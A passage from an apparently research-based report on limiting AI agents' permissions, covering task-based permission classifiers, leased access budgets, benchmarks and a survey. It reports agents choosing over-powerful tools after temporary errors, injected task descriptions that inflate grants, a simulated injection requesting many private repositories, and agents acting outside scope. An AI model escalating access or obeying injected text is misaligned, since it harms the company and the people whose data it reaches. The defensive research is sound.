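With only a role, an agent held about 11 of the 15 permissions on average, and adding the classifier reduced that to about two. Most of what remained was useful, since only about 0.5 of the roughly 4.9 points the classifier granted per task were excess.

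The 84.4% also counts permissions that the system was wrong to withhold, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The last column is therefore at least as important. It shows that nearly a quarter of tasks couldn't proceed without more access, though with only 100 test tasks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%.

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that the classifier would be ready for use only if it left fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and had a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the types of permission. No setting met both conditions. The recommended setting had a precision of 0.915 but left 21% of tasks without a permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples instead of training, reduced that share to 11%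 at its usual setting, but it gave 42% of tasks a permission they didn't need.

A better classifier may not solve this, because some of the permissions were too broad. The permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of all the excess grants, and it covered both harmless and sensitive tables. Noyan got a better result by replacing the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list of tasks that may send it. Precision rose to 0.940, and the share of tasks missing a permission they needed fell to 18%. The finance company could divide "read the database" into "read published prices" and "read customer accounts" before predicting which tasks need each permission.

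The prohibitions did nothing in normal use because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, the prohibitions removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the data department, for example, agents couldn't make web requests for 28 tasks because their role also allowed them to read uploaded files, although none of those tasks involved an uploaded file. Noyan suggests, but hasn't tested, blocking a pair only when an agent tries to use the second permission, which would have let through 56 of the 57 blocked tasks.

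He also tested the system only on honest tasks. He trained and tested the classifier on the same six departments, so its accuracy in a new department is unknown. The evaluation is good evidence that roles give agents far more access than their tasks need, but weaker evidence that this classifier is ready for a company to use.

### The cost of refusing by mistake

Suppose the finance assistant handles 1,000 tasks a month and 23% of them, or 230, stop for lack of a permission. If sorting out each one takes £2 of someone's time, the refusals cost £460 a month. (All these figures except the 23% are invented.) A fixed role would save that money, so the benefit of leaving the extra permissions in place, n·v, is £460 a month.

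If misusing those permissions once would cost £10,000 and the caution factor is 3, the break-even rate is £460 ÷ £30,000, or one misuse in 65 months. The company should keep the fixed role only if it is confident that the extra access will cause harm less often than that. It probably can't be that confident about an assistant that can read the accounts and send email.

However, 230 refusals a month is about 11 every working day. If a person has to approve each exception, they could develop approval fatigue and let an attacker's request through with the legitimate ones. Wrongful refusals can therefore weaken security as well as slow down work.

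The company can measure this before it blocks anything by running what Noyan calls an observe-only deployment. The classifier makes its predictions and the system records any use outside them, but the agent keeps its usual access. After a month, staff would know how many tasks the classifier would have stopped and could correct its most common mistakes. The agent still has its excess authority during that month, so the company should set the fixed ceiling first.

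The classifier's delay is a smaller problem. Noyan cites published speeds of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for models like his and up to a second for Claude Haiku, though he didn't measure them himself. Waiting for a person to grant a missing permission takes much longer, which matters most when an SRE agent is working at night.

### Ambiguous and manipulated tasks

If a finance manager types "Sort out the Henderson invoice", she could mean that the assistant should check it, pay it or cancel it. A classifier that sets permissions from her request would grant too much if it allowed all three, and would block the work if it picked the wrong one. It would be better for the assistant to start with permission to read the invoice and ask her what she wants.

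Even a clear task may have several minimal sets of permissions, like the failing build that an agent could diagnose in two ways. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. In Microsoft Graph, which programs use to reach Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had several minimal sets, each allowing different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Ranking permissions by level often doesn't show which set to choose. Microsoft's scale assigns the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses where a service accepts requests) and one that reaches 11.

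Manipulation is more worrying. The agent can't influence Noyan's classifier once the task has begun, but an attacker may influence the task description. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if it read a poisoned description. For example, an employee might forward a supplier's email to the assistant as a task, and the email might say that answering it requires access to every customer's account.

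This makes computed permissions a poor choice for the public HR assistant. Its tasks come from applicants, so an attacker can write the whole task description. The assistant also has only a few tasks, which need nearly the same permissions every time. A small fixed set suits it better. Computing permissions makes the most sense for an internal agent whose tasks vary a lot and whose instructions come from people the company can identify.

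The access an agent needs can also change during a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting from one file to another. At first it needs only the original file and its test. Later it needs the other file, but only for one step. A grant that lasts for the whole task would leave that file open to the agent after the step is over. PORTICO, the control system in the paper, opens the file when the agent reaches the step and closes it afterwards. The agent can request only access that the task's rules already list, so it can't get into an unrelated file by inventing a reason.

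### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more general version of this idea. Under elastic least privilege, an agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most that the agent may acquire without a policy change. The ceiling, as described earlier, forbids certain operations and combinations altogether.

Anything above the baseline comes as a lease, which ends after a fixed time unless the agent gives it up sooner. In the worked example, the agent can hold a right to read for up to 60 minutes and a right to write for up to 20. Leases use up a budget that refills slowly, and the cost per minute is

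cost = s × the sum of (h × w) over all the leases the agent holds.

Here w is the power of the permission, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made other requests recently. The multiplier s is 1.5 if the session has one of the three properties in the Rule of Two and 3 if it has two. The ceiling blocks any request that would give the session all three.

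When a user asks the GitHub assistant to fix a failing build in a public repository, the session already has one property because the assistant's baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted input. This makes s 1.5. Before requesting anything, the assistant can calculate that reading the code would use 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository would add a second property, so holding both rights would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

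The assistant requests only read access at first and finds the fault in six minutes. It then requests write access, for which the price has risen to 14 units a minute because it made another request recently. It uploads the fix within six minutes and gives up both leases. The job costs 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If it had requested both rights for 20 minutes at the start, it would have spent 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

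Even if an agent ignored how much of its budget each request used, the program that issues credentials would still refuse anything above the ceiling, end each lease on time and withdraw all the extra access when the budget ran out. The owner could also notice an attack more easily. In a simulated injection, an agent requested one private repository after another until its remaining budget didn't cover the ninth. The owner then received one request for 22 repositories during a task to summarise issues, instead of 22 separate prompts that each looked routine.

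Elastic least privilege is a proposal that nobody has tested empirically. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers only to illustrate the design. One weakness they acknowledge is that an attacker could make the agent waste its budget, leaving it unable to do its real work.

It is also uncertain whether visible prices would change what agents choose. If they don't, the fixed limits still help, but agents will spend their budgets on access they don't need, and legitimate tasks will stop more often.

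### Can agents judge what they need?

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how agents choose between tools in 544 simulated scenarios. In one, a user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three ordinary tools can do this through the HR system, and three more powerful ones can do it by other means, such as using master credentials to rewrite every company directory. In every scenario, all six available tools can complete the task, so an agent never needs a more powerful one.

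As noted earlier, six of the 11 models used a powerful tool too early, before trying all three ordinary tools, in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Failures made agents much more likely to choose powerful tools. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only five scenarios, but it did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 more after trying two. This is a concern for SRE agents, which work when systems are already failing. Infrastructure tasks also had some of the highest rates of choosing powerful tools.

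Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its early use of powerful tools. One such method cut a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's early use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at early use worked better. It brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27% with little loss of general ability, but that is still too high for a company to rely on the model alone.

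Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models in October 2026 to test whether it helps to tell an agent how powerful each tool is. Some runs added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Others added an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry tools at the same level first. Further runs used both, neither, or an irrelevant label giving the tool's response time.

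The labels reduced early use of powerful tools on every model that had room to improve, and the irrelevant labels didn't. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But most of that improvement was only a delay. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool, although retrying an ordinary one would have worked. The original measure doesn't count such cases, so it can make a model look much more careful than it is. Without labels or the instruction, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%.

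A stricter measure is how often the agent finished the task without any powerful tool. The table gives the results for the five largest models.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
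| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. That counts as an unfinished task, so its low scores don't mean that it misused its access. A company might prefer that behaviour when the task is deleting a database, but not when it is restarting a website.

Labels and an instruction take little effort to add, and a company should probably use both. The labels must come from someone the company trusts, because agents can follow wrong ones. When Parkinson and colleagues tested two small models with 30% of the label values replaced by random numbers, most of the effect remained. The experiment didn't include a budget, leases or any other enforcement, so it doesn't test elastic least privilege as a whole. It used simulated tools and ran each condition once, and newer models may behave differently.

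Choosing among six tools is also easier than listing every permission a task will need. Two other benchmarks are closer to testing the harder task. In AuthBench, a model must write the smallest sufficient set of permissions, a decision that *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) places before the work begins. FORTIS tests whether models choose skills and tools above the privilege level they need, using five levels that the models aren't shown. Good results on AuthBench would be more useful than good results on FORTIS as evidence for letting a model draft its own permissions, though the model still shouldn't be able to approve them.

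For tasks that an agent repeats, the company can test which permissions are necessary instead of asking a model. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Aletheia* for the rule files that coding agents read, which an attacker can use to make an agent request too many permissions. Their program removes one permission, runs the task again in an isolated environment and checks the result. If the result still passes, the task didn't need that permission. The finance company could test its monthly report in the same way, but a test's result holds only for the task tested.

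### Who should decide

Many companies may not know whether their agents have too much access. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* covers an August 2026 survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates. Of these leaders, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Of that group, 29.2% (about 19% of the whole sample) reported a measurable effect on the business, such as a data leak or a financial loss.

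Although 48.5% of the companies were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. At least 16% were therefore very confident without the access limits to justify it. About a third checked an agent's authority when it tried to act.

Cequence Security, a vendor that benefits if companies are worried, commissioned the survey. "Outside its intended scope" could cover anything from a badly addressed email to a deleted database. The survey report calls the gap between what agents hold and what they need the direct cause of the 65%, but a survey of this kind can't establish that. The difference between confidence and practice is harder to dismiss, because both figures come from the companies' own answers.

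A named person should be responsible for deciding each agent's capabilities. The manager responsible for the agent's work is usually the best choice, because she knows its tasks and can judge how refusing a capability would affect them. The security team should still set the upper limit, and software should make individual decisions within those limits. Users can narrow what the agent may do for them, and the agent can ask for more, but neither should be able to widen the limits.

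People also need a way to check how an agent uses their authority. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to delegate a limited task, see how the agent used that authority, step in while it is working and contest the result afterwards. Short leases make this harder unless the system records why it granted each one, because the access may have expired by the time anyone checks.

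### When to decide again

Any of four changes should reopen the decision, even if nobody has touched the permissions.

| Change | What to reconsider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | What the agent can do with all its tools together | An email tool for an assistant that already reads CVs |
| New audience | The rate of misuse, and whose authority the agent uses | A staff-only HR assistant opens to the public |
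| New purpose | Which tasks the agent has, and the least each one needs | An assistant that summarised GitHub issues starts fixing builds |
| New model | How often the agent will use, misuse or avoid its permissions | Anthropic's incident agent after its move to Opus 4.5 |

Companies are most likely to overlook a change of model, because the tools and the written purpose stay the same. In the October experiment, with identical tools and prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 7.9% of scenarios and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 77.2%. A company that switched from Sonnet to Qwen would have the same permissions but a much higher m. If a model also computes the permissions, changing that model should prompt a review too. Noyan notes that a provider could update an outside model and change its results without the company knowing.

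How an agent uses its permissions can also be a reason to reopen the decision. In the elastic design, an audit counts how often the agent leases each permission. One that it needed in, say, eight of its last ten tasks would become a candidate for the baseline, and baseline permissions it hasn't used would become candidates for removal. The owner decides on these changes and should review the whole baseline each time, since a series of small, sensible additions can recreate the broad role the company wanted to avoid.

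A review is of little use if the company finds excess authority and then forgets about it. Security teams can track software flaws by their public catalogue numbers, called CVEs, until someone installs a fix, but an agent's excess access has no such number. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) therefore proposes a lasting record for each case, with an owner and a description of the task and the access. The record stays open until someone narrows the access, adds the missing control, accepts the risk or verifies that the problem has gone.

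Acceptance of a risk should have an end date, because it was given for a particular model and audience. During a review, the agent can usually keep its read access, but a person should approve its changes until the company has evidence of how it now behaves. For an SRE agent, the company should gather this evidence on test servers before the next outage.
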